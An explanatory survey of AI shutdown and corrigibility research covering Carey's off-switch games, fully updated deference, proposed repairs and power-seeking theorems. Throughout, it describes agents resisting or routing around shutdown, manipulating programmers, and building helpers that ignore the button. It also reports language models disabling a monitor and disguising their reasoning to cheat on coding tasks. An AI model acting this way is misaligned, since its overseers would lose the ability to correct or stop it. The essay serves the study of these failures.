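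Carey chose these numbers to illustrate a point, and they don't estimate how often programmers make such mistakes. The tolerable error rate depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If it were −500 instead of −50, the value would reach zero at a q of 0.6%.

Other mistakes can have the same effect as a reversed sign. If the programmer types 2 + cθ, where c should be −52, the agent ignores every order whenever c is above −1, because the risky path's reward is then always greater than 1. Moving the decimal point two places, to −0.52, therefore does as much harm as reversing the sign, but moving it one place, to −5.2, does none, because the agent still finds the safe path better when θ = 1.

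### Why a shutdown option doesn't help

In Carey's second game, the middle state becomes a button state, where the human can order the agent to shut down. The agent still decides whether to comply, and shutting down gives a reward of 0.

With the right formula, the agent uses this option well. Suppose θ = 1 and the human orders the risky path by mistake. The agent moves to the middle state, where the human orders it to shut down. One of the two orders must have been a mistake. The first state has two actions and the middle state has three, so a random choice is more likely to produce the wrong order in the first. The agent therefore puts the probability that θ = 1 at about 60%. It expects −29 from carrying on, so it shuts down.

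With the faulty formula, the agent expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it carries on. The highest achievable value is still −1.05. A human who never slips needs the shutdown option only when the formula is wrong, and in that case the agent ignores it. The faulty agent therefore fails the first requirement of corrigibility as Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015, that an agent should have an incentive to shut down when told to.

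The agent refuses even though it is very unsure what carrying on is worth. It believes the value could be 2 or 54, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 26. If its belief were a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the rule Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive would have it defer to a noisily rational human with β = 2. But their theorem for a rational human gives an agent a positive incentive to wait only if it believes the action might be better than doing nothing and might also be worse. This agent believes carrying on is better in either case, so it has nothing to gain from letting a human veto its plan.

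*The Veto Variable* calls an agent's objective settled if the agent sees no value in an override, either as evidence about the goal or as a correction of its errors in pursuing that goal. By that test, the faulty agent's objective is settled from the start, although the agent has learned nothing about θ.

### The assumption that fails

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot which infers θ does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. Carey says the theorem doesn't apply to the faulty agent because it requires a correct belief about θ, which an agent with the wrong formula won't form.

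A correct belief about θ would not stop this agent from ignoring shutdown. The proof also requires the robot's expected reward to match what the human would receive, so the robot needs the right formula. Deferring has a positive value for the human in the shutdown game, but the agent computes that value with the wrong formula, 2 + 52θ.

Carey adds, without working through examples, that a wrong prior could cause the same problem and a wrong discount rate could cause related ones. Suppose the agent has the right formula but starts with a probability below about 1 in 10,000 that θ = 1. An order to take the safe path multiplies the odds by 199, which leaves the probability under 1.9%, so the agent takes the risky path. A shutdown order in the middle state multiplies the odds by a further 298, but an agent that started below about 1 in 1.5 million will refuse that order too. More orders would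 eventually make it obey, unless its starting probability was exactly zero, but the game has only two.

A wrong discount factor can make the agent as insensitive to orders as the wrong sign does. Suppose the risky path gives a reward of 2 at once and, if θ = 1, a loss of 52 arrives 38 steps later. With the human's discount factor of 0.99, that loss counts as 35.5, so the safe path is far better when θ = 1. If the programmer types 0.9, the loss counts as only 0.95, and the risky path appears to be worth at least 1.05 whatever θ is.

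### Replies to Carey

One reply is that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly. A programmer could also reverse the sign in an ordinary agent's reward function, or in the code that reads the off switch. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work for a shutdown command to work, but would prefer a shutdown mechanism small enough to verify separately. Operators reach for a shutdown button when other precautions have failed, such as when the agent is already ignoring their instructions. A button that works only if the reward formula, the prior and the agent's way of classifying actions are all free of critical errors is least dependable in those situations.

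The earlier papers also never claimed robustness to such errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work and warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Milli and colleagues write that a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, and that the autonomy advantage can "easily become the rebellion regret". Carey's games are consistent with both papers' theorems and show how large the losses can be when the theorems' assumptions don't hold.

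Milli and colleagues' test for missing features would catch this sign error if the game were repeated. Under the faulty formula, no θ explains an order to take the safe path, so if the robot received a few such orders during its trial period, it would keep obeying afterwards. Carey agrees that the test prevents bad plans as long as the agent's model of the world is sound. But the test needs a series of rounds in which the robot obeys unconditionally, and Carey's game has only one round.

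The most substantial reply is that the agent's prior was too narrow. A designer could have the agent treat the sign as unknown too. Suppose the faulty agent assigns a 1% probability to the sign being wrong, and the human orders the safe path. That order would be a slip under every hypothesis except that the sign is wrong and θ = 1, so the probability of that hypothesis rises from 0.5% to 50%. The risky path is now worth −11 on average, and the agent takes the safe one. An initial probability of just over 0.5% that the sign was wrong would have been enough.

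So a little doubt in the right place repairs the agent completely, but it is hard to know where to put it. Carey argues that an agent protected in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. A formula with 30 signs that might be wrong has about a billion possible combinations, before counting missing features or misclassified actions. Designers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs themselves and let the agent learn the right things in every future situation where its values might turn out to be wrong.

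This argument is a stronger objection to the claim that uncertainty can replace a working off switch than to including the most likely errors in the prior. Including them takes little effort and, as the calculation shows, can be very effective.

### Fully updated deference

Even if a designer finds a broad prior and the agent learns well from it, the agent may lose its reason to defer, because eventually the human has nothing left to teach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

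Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, illustrates the problem using an agent that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch. The agent infers that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers the two equally likely. If each is worthless to someone who wants the other, then making either one, or half of each, achieves on average 50% of what is possible. If people left to themselves would achieve 60%, the agent should let the programmer switch it off. If a thousand such theories were still open, it should allow shutdown even if people would achieve only slightly more than 0.1%.

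But the agent can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right and then act on it. If finding out uses up 5% of the value, this achieves 95%, and 60% is no longer good enough. The agent has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns the answer, as long as it expects to learn it later.

Keeping the agent from learning would not restore its reason to defer, because the agent could then infer nothing about people's wishes from their actions, including their reaching for the off switch.

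When the agent's conclusions are right, its refusals may do no harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever it should, given what the human has seen, if four conditions hold:

- The agent knows the human's values.
- Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
- The human never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
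- The agent knows everything the human has observed.

The first condition means that the agent has learned all it can about the human's values. The result also assumes that the agent maximises the human's actual reward, which Carey's faulty agent doesn't do.

Even an agent that meets these conditions isn't necessarily under the human's control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down at the right times, because it has worked out what the user wants. If the user's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey, its behaviour would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting down, but it would carry on even if they told it to shut down.

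Russell's main reply, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, is that the example builds in a terrible prior. An agent could become certain that people want paperclips only if its designer had given every other possibility a probability of zero. Russell proposes that the agent start with a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. He also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action and might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line or using up scarce resources. Nobody needs to object if staying on is certain to be harmless, but otherwise an agent in the off-switch game would propose it and accept a refusal.

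Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops deferring once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He worries that this average will be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to write. Nobody would need to switch off an agent with a perfect rule, but if the rule were missing one line, the agent wouldn't let anyone add it.

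Russell thinks this understates the progress made by having the agent learn what people value. He compares it to writing down a method for finding square roots and proving it correct, which does more than postpone the problem of finding one. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably far simpler than the preferences themselves, but says this doesn't help with shutdown if the rule is wrong.

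Astral Codex Ten says that Yudkowsky is right if the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. Russell accepts that the agent's prior might exclude people's exact values, but says that a close approximation would be good enough. If maximising the approximation gives people 99.9% of the value they would get from maximising the true version, that is probably still much better than they could do on their own.

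That percentage measures the outcome, but an agent that learns by Bayes' rule doesn't choose among its candidates by outcome. When the truth is missing from them, it settles on the one that best predicts the evidence. The robot whose owner wanted mugs left at weekends did this and earned 8 a week out of a possible 20. A formula that looks nearly right doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since Carey's faulty formula differs from the right one by a single character. These examples show that uncorrectable errors are possible in simple models, which is enough to reject "should never happen" as a guarantee, but they don't show whether a carefully built agent with a broad prior would make one.

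A fully updated agent may still have one reason to listen to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with perfect knowledge of the person's values could lack a key fact about the world and choose an action the person knows would be disastrous. Yudkowsky's argument is about values, so it doesn't remove this reason. But this is only a reason to hear what the person knows, and the agent could do that and still make the decision itself.

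## Attempts to keep the shutdown command working

Carey's faulty agent ignores the shutdown command because it uses its incorrect reward function to decide whether to obey. Most proposed repairs either take that decision away from the agent or change what it gains by refusing.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such a repair should achieve. The agent's reward function should:

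- give it a reason to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button
- give it no reason to stop people from pressing the button
- give it no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it
- give it a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise make it pursue its normal task

These requirements apply to the agent's incentives as well as its behaviour. Soares and colleagues reject designs that leave the agent with a reason to resist shutdown and then block its ways of resisting. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

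### Forced shutdown

In Carey's next game, the programmers hard-code the agent to obey any shutdown order it receives in the middle state. The human orders the safe path, then orders a shutdown if the agent reaches the middle state. An agent with the right formula takes the safe path, for a reward of 1. An agent with a faulty formula goes on to the middle state and shuts down, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with −1.05 when the agent could refuse.

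A human who uses θ can do better still. When θ = 0, the risky path gives 2 whichever formula the agent has, so the human should order the risky path and let the agent finish. The average is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45, close to the 1.5 that an agent that always obeys would get.

If there is also a path around the middle state, the faulty agent takes it. The agent thinks carrying on is always better than shutting down, so it expects a shutdown order only by mistake, about once in 300 visits. It expects 28 from carrying on, so passing through the middle state would lower its expected reward by about 0.09. Because it goes around, the human never gets to give the order. The cases in which the formula is faulty and θ = 1 again contribute −2.5, and the game has a negative value.

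### Rewarding shutdown

A designer could instead offer the agent a reward for shutting down. To get the faulty agent to shut down, this reward must be more than the 28 it expects from carrying on. But an agent with the right formula can earn at most 2 in any other way, so it also goes to the middle state and shuts down, and the human always gets 0.

Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen shutdown reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 point of task value to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

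| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage them | Encourage them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent has a reason to leave the programmers alone only in the middle row. An agent that has a larger shutdown reward but cannot press its own button might do harm on purpose so that someone presses it.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless defends agents whose goal is to shut down. Such an agent would press the shutdown button if it could reach it, so if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of doing damage. Goldstein argues that the risk of manipulation is less serious than it looks. The proposal drops the requirement that an agent have no reason to cause its own shutdown, and the designer must keep the button out of the agent's reach to get any work from it.

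### Utility indifference

In the table, the shutdown reward of 10 works because it equals what the agent would get by carrying on. If the agent could expect more from carrying on, it would again have a reason to prevent shutdown. A method called utility indifference adjusts the shutdown reward to keep the two amounts equal.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system that turns against people. Between the detonator and the explosives is a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always sets them off. The designer adjusts the AI's utility function so that, on average, it values an explosion exactly as much as a failure to explode:

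adjusted value = original value − average value if the charge explodes + average value if it fails

The adjustment applies only to outcomes in which the charge explodes, so the AI has no reason to complicate its plans by seizing the detonator. The designer doesn't need to know what the AI values, and can check the adjustment by comparing the two averages. The event has to be truly random because the formula doesn't work if the AI works out in advance that the charge cannot fail.

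Carey tests a simple version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent expects from carrying on after it reaches the middle state. The faulty agent therefore expects 28 from the middle state whether or not it shuts down. If going around that state lowers its reward by 0.1, it expects 27.9 from doing so. It then goes through the middle state and shuts down when told to, and the human can again average 0.9. If going around raises its reward by 0.1, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it expects 28.1 and goes around, and the game has a negative value for the human. Whether the repair works therefore depends on a trivial gain or loss that the designer may not control.

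The designer could also compensate the agent for what it would have earned by avoiding the middle state. But an agent that is always exactly indifferent has no preferred action, and the obvious way to break the tie is to let the human decide. Carey objects that the agent would then defer to the human wherever shutdown was possible, because it would be indifferent there between shutting down and its best alternative. This would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy, and Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

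### Helpers that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues analyse a more careful version, which adds a correction to the shutdown reward after each possible first action. They prove that the agent then picks whichever action would be best for its task if nobody were going to press the button. It won't give up any task value to make a button press more or less likely.

The agent also won't give up any reward to prepare for shutdown. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take extra work that lowers its reward by 0.1. Leaving out this feature would lower the shutdown reward by 1,000, but the correction would rise by the same amount. The agent therefore builds machines that ignore the button.

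The agent can even gain by having the button pressed. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected reward is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, heads is the only outcome without a press. The correction makes a press worth as much as that outcome, so its expected reward rises to 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to causing damage after every bad outcome, so that someone would press it.

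Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of conditional reasoning might solve the coin problem. Carey and Everitt describe a method of this type, causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent evaluates how well it would do its task if someone outside the situation set the button to "not pressed", and how well it would shut down if they set it to "pressed", then adds the two values. The arm no longer raises the value of the task, which is 5 either way, because setting the button from outside doesn't change the coin. The agent also has a reason to do the extra work on the machinery, since one of the two values measures how well it would shut down.

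A causally indifferent agent still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to shut it down. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into preparing for shutdown. With no limit on that effort, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could stop.

### A small module that programmers can verify

Carey concludes from these games that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module that only watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions, so that programmers can verify it separately. Carey adds that the agent should have no reason to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight reason to keep it, even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

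Forced shutdown provides the override, but this isn't enough. Even a perfectly written module is useless if the agent avoids the states where it works, as the agent that walked around the middle state did. Giving the agent a slight incentive to keep the module would also break the ties that were a problem for utility indifference. Carey thinks a learning agent with these properties is feasible but doesn't give a design for one.

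### Defining an agent that people can shut down

Carey and Everitt ask how an agent must behave for a shutdown command to protect its user. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience. If the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and any helpers it has created shut down.
- Vigilance. The agent ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they have seen, carrying on would be worse on average.
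- Caution. Shutting the agent down never leaves the human with a negative expected reward.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected reward is at least 0. Whenever shutting down would be better, the human asks for it and the agent complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The expected reward is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would not give a negative expected reward.

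Caution is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a power grid, so that switching the agent off would be worth −100 to the human, while leaving it on is worth −10. Even a vigilant human would leave it on, and would still be worse off than if there had never been an agent.

The definition allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also trick people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total benefit was positive. But Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has the obedience and vigilance properties exactly when it never leaves people worse off than shutting down would, however their values change, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant. The chatbot that worked out its user's wishes and then did the opposite of what the user said fails this test.

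Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. Obedience would rule out the agent in Carey's games that goes around the button, because an agent that has left the middle state can't shut down on request. Vigilance and caution are harder to specify because both depend on the human's true reward function. An agent that checked vigilance with the faulty formula would conclude that shutdown was never needed, and so would treat keeping the human uninformed as harmless.

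Carey and Everitt accept the objection that an algorithm requiring the true reward function is not a satisfactory solution, since a designer who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest that approximate methods may be enough. For example, AI advisers could keep people vigilant by debating the merits of a plan, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Nobody knows how close these methods come to meeting the definition, which requires vigilance with probability one.

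### Safety rewards that outrank the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi avoids the need for the human's true reward function by giving the agent separate rewards for safe behaviour. An impossibility result for POMDPs motivates the design. It considers problems with three features:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it receives 0 forever.
- It can rewire its reward, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary one.
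- Some states that people consider catastrophic have a positive reward.

Nayebi argues that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every problem of this kind. The agent won't switch itself off as long as continuing is worth more than 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and ordinary rewards are at most 1, an agent that rewires its reward to 3 at every step gets a discounted total of 30, while nothing else can give it more than 10. If the agent has to go through a catastrophe to reach a large reward, it will.

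Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. Fixing the reward for being off at 0 rules out the compensation that utility indifference provides. The agent also counts rewired rewards as real gains, whereas an agent that judged the future by its present reward function would have no reason to rewire it. The result is therefore a warning about naive designs, and it doesn't exclude every reward function. Nayebi's own agent maximises a single number, the weighted sum of five rewards:

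- Deference gives +1 for waiting for the human's approval and −1 for acting without it or switching off unasked.
- Switch access subtracts any change in the probability that the off switch works.
- Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact subtracts the agent's effect on how well someone could pursue a range of other goals.
- The task reward can take any value from −B to B.

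The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in this order and must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest penalty the agent can receive for a side effect. With B = 10 and c = 0.1, weights of 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 are enough. Suppose waiting came with a lie, the largest possible side effects and the worst task result, while acting came with the best possible value of each. Waiting would still score 10 more.

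The agent therefore always waits for approval in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, even if its task reward has the wrong sign. If the deference reward had the wrong sign, however, the agent would be rewarded for acting without approval. The design still requires a few rewards to be correct, but these may be easier to check than a description of everything people want.

Always waiting can lower performance. In the file-deletion game, it lowered the average payoff by 3/4 unless the assistant could tell the user which code it had. Nayebi's agent can send messages, so its loss depends on how much it can explain.

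Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. If an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, a human who approves everything loses 2. Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's result to prove that the human's expected reward is at least 0 if the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe.

### Learned safety rewards and long tasks

In practice, an agent would have to learn these rewards, and would make some errors. Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes side effects by

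(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × reward error)

where each Δ is the smallest gain from correcting one of these failures. With the weights above, the three gains are 10, 210 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the probability is at most 5.5%. But the combined reward can be as large as 1,010, so an error of 0.01 is about one part in 100,000. Larger weights would increase the gains, but they would also magnify errors in the safety rewards.

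The abstract describes the reward error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to establish from data. A learned reward could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare emergency.

The guarantee for tasks with many rounds has a more serious limitation, because it requires the gain from waiting now to outweigh anything the agent might lose later. If M is the largest possible reward in one round and γ is the discount factor, the proof assumes the later loss could be as large as 2Mγ/(1 − γ). The gain in one round can't exceed 2M, so the condition can't hold when γ is 0.5 or more. With γ = 0.99, this bound on the later loss is 99 times the largest possible gain.

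Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights alone can't solve this and suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping all of them to a smaller range wouldn't help, because it would reduce the possible gain and loss by the same factor. The proof would need a better estimate of how much one decision can affect later rewards.

Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies to this design too. They warned that an agent penalized for deception would look for ways to mislead people that the designer's definition didn't cover. A true statement can mislead, for example. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replies that the low-impact reward discourages true statements that would lead to irreversible results, and that it also stops the agent from hoarding options. Both claims depend on the designer choosing a wide enough range of other goals to protect.

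The workshop version also changes how the agent measures its impact. The agent compares the future with what would have happened if it had done nothing for one step, rather than with the present. This avoids penalizing it for changes it didn't cause. Nayebi writes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Someone could also tamper with the agent and replace its safety rewards. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. An agent could be built to misbehave only if some other program eventually stops running, and no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

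### Acting as though refusal were free

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any reward function and changes what the agent gains from resisting. The method treats a shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal. It has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them.
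2. Predict the long-run value of each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses all updates. Give the agent this prediction as an immediate reward for choosing the action, whichever version it chooses, and set its discount factor to 0.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts updates.

Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target worth 10, but on the way it crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can also make a detour to disable the tile, which lowers the value of the trip to 9. With δ = 0.1, the choices compare as follows:

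| Choice | Original value | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The original robot refuses shutdown, and if the designer removed its ability to refuse, it would make the detour. The transformed robot goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Because its discount factor is 0, the loss of future rewards from a shutdown doesn't affect its choices.

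Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone first requests an update. This holds for any goal that doesn't value its own survival, if the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. It also holds in POMDPs if the agent can observe its own goal. No other goal that accepts updates in Hudson's sense performs better.

The transformation doesn't correct the original goal. In Carey's game, the faulty agent would still take the risky path, but it would accept a shutdown order in the middle state. However, it would go around that state if doing so gained it 0.1. The predicted value is calculated as if the agent could refuse shutdown, so the detour's 0.1 advantage has nothing to do with the button. This agent is still corrigible under Hudson's definition, because the possibility of an update doesn't affect its choice.

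Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that it may do damage before anyone can stop it. Hudson suggests making interference with the update channel at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent and adding incentives for cautious behaviour. Whether interference was disadvantageous also decided whether utility indifference worked in Carey's games.

An extension covers helpers and successors by penalising any action that creates an agent without this property, so the designer has to know which actions do that. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests starting with those that train a neural network on an untransformed goal.

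### Testing the transformation

In Hudson's first gridworld, an agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but leave an authorised one working. The transformed agent usually did so. Agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for accepting updates or hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In a second gridworld, an agent picked fruit and received an update if a supervisor saw it pick unripe fruit. A large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation overall, but made the agent ignore ripe fruit and look for a supervisor.

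In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the prompt mentioned a way to disable the monitor, they used it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat 92% of the time, as expected if the transformation does not change the original goal.

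This shows that the models could follow a description of the transformed goal. It doesn't show what they would do after training on it, and the experiment didn't compare the description with a plain instruction to leave the monitor on. In training, the agent would also have to learn to predict the value of refusing updates while learning to accept them. Hudson proposes that during training the "accept" version should accept updates only with a probability that decreases as training continues.

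### No preference for a longer run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's preference for staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the condition that the agent prefers one possible history to another only if both have the same length. For example, the agent can prefer collecting four coins to three in a run of ten steps, but it has no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of five.

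A designer can't directly observe that an agent has no preference between shorter and longer runs, so the training method uses random choice between them as evidence. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where the agents could press a button to make the game last longer. An agent gets less reward for a run if it has often chosen that length before. The researchers measured neutrality, which is whether the agent chose each length equally often, and usefulness, which is how many coins it collected compared with the most possible for that length.

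Suppose an agent can collect at most two coins in a short game and four in a long one. If it plays each length half the time and collects every coin, it gets the maximum score on both measures. It averages three coins, while an agent that always extended the game would average four. Cullen and colleagues found that their trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds, and they conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

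Hudson objects that such agents may perform worse and may still not be corrigible. An agent that compares histories one length at a time treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose a command fails to stop the agent one time in a million. When the agent compares the long histories with each other, it considers only the cases where the command failed, so it could have a reason to prepare for them even if that makes its work before shutdown worse. Gridworlds where a button reliably lengthens the game don't test for this.

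### The repairs compared

The repairs differ most in what the designer still has to get right:

| Repair | What it protects against | What it assumes | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced shutdown | Refusing a shutdown order | The agent can't avoid receiving the order | Small: 1.45 instead of 1.5 in Carey's game |
| Large reward for shutdown | Refusing a shutdown order | The agent can't easily cause its own shutdown | A sound agent may shut down and do no work |
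| Utility indifference | Giving up task value to prevent or cause a button press | Avoiding the button has a cost, and the agent can't create helpers or link the button to bad luck | No loss before shutdown if these assumptions hold |
| Causal indifference | The same, and helpers that ignore the button | People notice problems without the agent's help | Some effort goes into preparing for shutdown |
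| Obedience, vigilance and caution | Refusal, keeping people uninformed, and becoming indispensable | The human's true reward function, or a close approximation | The agent gives up any plan that breaks a condition, and people must supervise it |
| Ranked safety rewards | Acting without approval because of an error in the task reward | Correct safety rewards and weights; the proof for long tasks fails at γ ≥ 0.5 | Up to 3/4 lost in the file game if the agent can't explain what it knows |
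| Corrigibility transformation | Refusing updates or giving up task value to avoid them | Accurate predictions, a cost for avoiding the update channel, and a list of actions that create unsafe helpers | No loss before the first update request, in theory |
| No preference between lengths | Giving up task value to delay shutdown | Training carries over to new situations, including very unlikely ones | The agent passes up gains that need a longer run |

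## How often reward errors lead an agent to avoid interruption

Carey's games show that a reward error can make an agent avoid shutdown. How often real errors do this depends on which errors designers and training methods tend to make, and nobody has a good record of those. Several papers count possible reward functions instead. If most of them give an agent a reason to stay on, an agent with the wrong reward function probably has that reason too, though this inference depends on what "most" means.

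### Counting reward functions

Suppose a robot must end up in one of four states and stay there: switched off, or standing in the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom. Its reward depends only on its state, and it maximises its long-run average reward, so how it gets there doesn't matter. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and only six of them give the 4 to being switched off. In the other 18, the robot does best to stay on. With 100 states instead of four, only one of which is off, staying on is best in 99% of the assignments.

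*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for MDPs by swapping rewards between states. If shutdown is best under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of another state where the agent could remain means shutdown is no longer best. So for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

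Avoiding shutdown can be seen as a way of keeping options open. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

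The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward and see the full state. A related result holds for every discount factor, but only if the options on each side of the choice match closely, which they do in few environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in partially observable tasks, but they don't prove this.

When Turner and colleagues say "most", they give every reordering of the rewards the same weight. Errors like those described so far, such as a reversed sign, a mistyped penalty or a missing feature, change the rewards in a pattern and leave much of the reward function intact, so they don't look like random reorderings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reorderings are more likely than others and that designers try to write good reward functions, but reply that good ones may still be hard to find. Alexander Turner's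 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible.

### Rewards that fit the training data

Training rules out any reward function that would have led to different behaviour, so a trained agent's reward function is not a random draw. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions that remain. In one example, an agent learns to play a game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything it did in training. When someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it to the end.

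Their theorem concerns an agent that enters a state it never saw in training and can't return to any familiar one. It can either shut down, which earns the reward of the "off" state once, or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping their rewards gives another reward function that fits the training data equally well. If the agent can reach and keep revisiting n of the new states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions favour staying on. This fraction is at least half for one such state and at least 90% for nine.

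A state counts towards n only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and then stays there. Its discounted visits add up to 3.9 when γ = 0.9, so the state counts, but only to 0.67 when γ = 0.8, so it doesn't.

The theorem also requires non-negative rewards. Suppose an agent receives −1 once for shutting down, or −0.5 per step for staying on its charging dock. With γ = 0.9, staying on the dock forever has a value of −5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying has a value of −10 and shutting down has a value of −0.5, so the agent still shuts down.

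Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions as simplifying assumptions. They also assume that training picks at random among the compatible reward functions, which matters most here because it affects how often the laundry robot stops working in a new home. In its first home, the robot behaved the same for any damage penalty L between 10 and 310. In the second home, where half the bags contain wool, it keeps checking bags only if L is below 70, and otherwise leaves them all. If every L from 10 to 310 is equally likely, 80% of the robots that did well in the first home leave all the bags in the second. None do if the designer's choice of L is always within 25 of the true value, 40.

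### An agent that can reach the button

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, models an agent's choice about its shutdown button without counting reward functions. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. It prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and causes the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents will often prevent or cause the press even when they have to give something up to do so.

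The proof relies on familiar conditions on rational choice, such as transitive preferences and planning backwards from later decisions. It also assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

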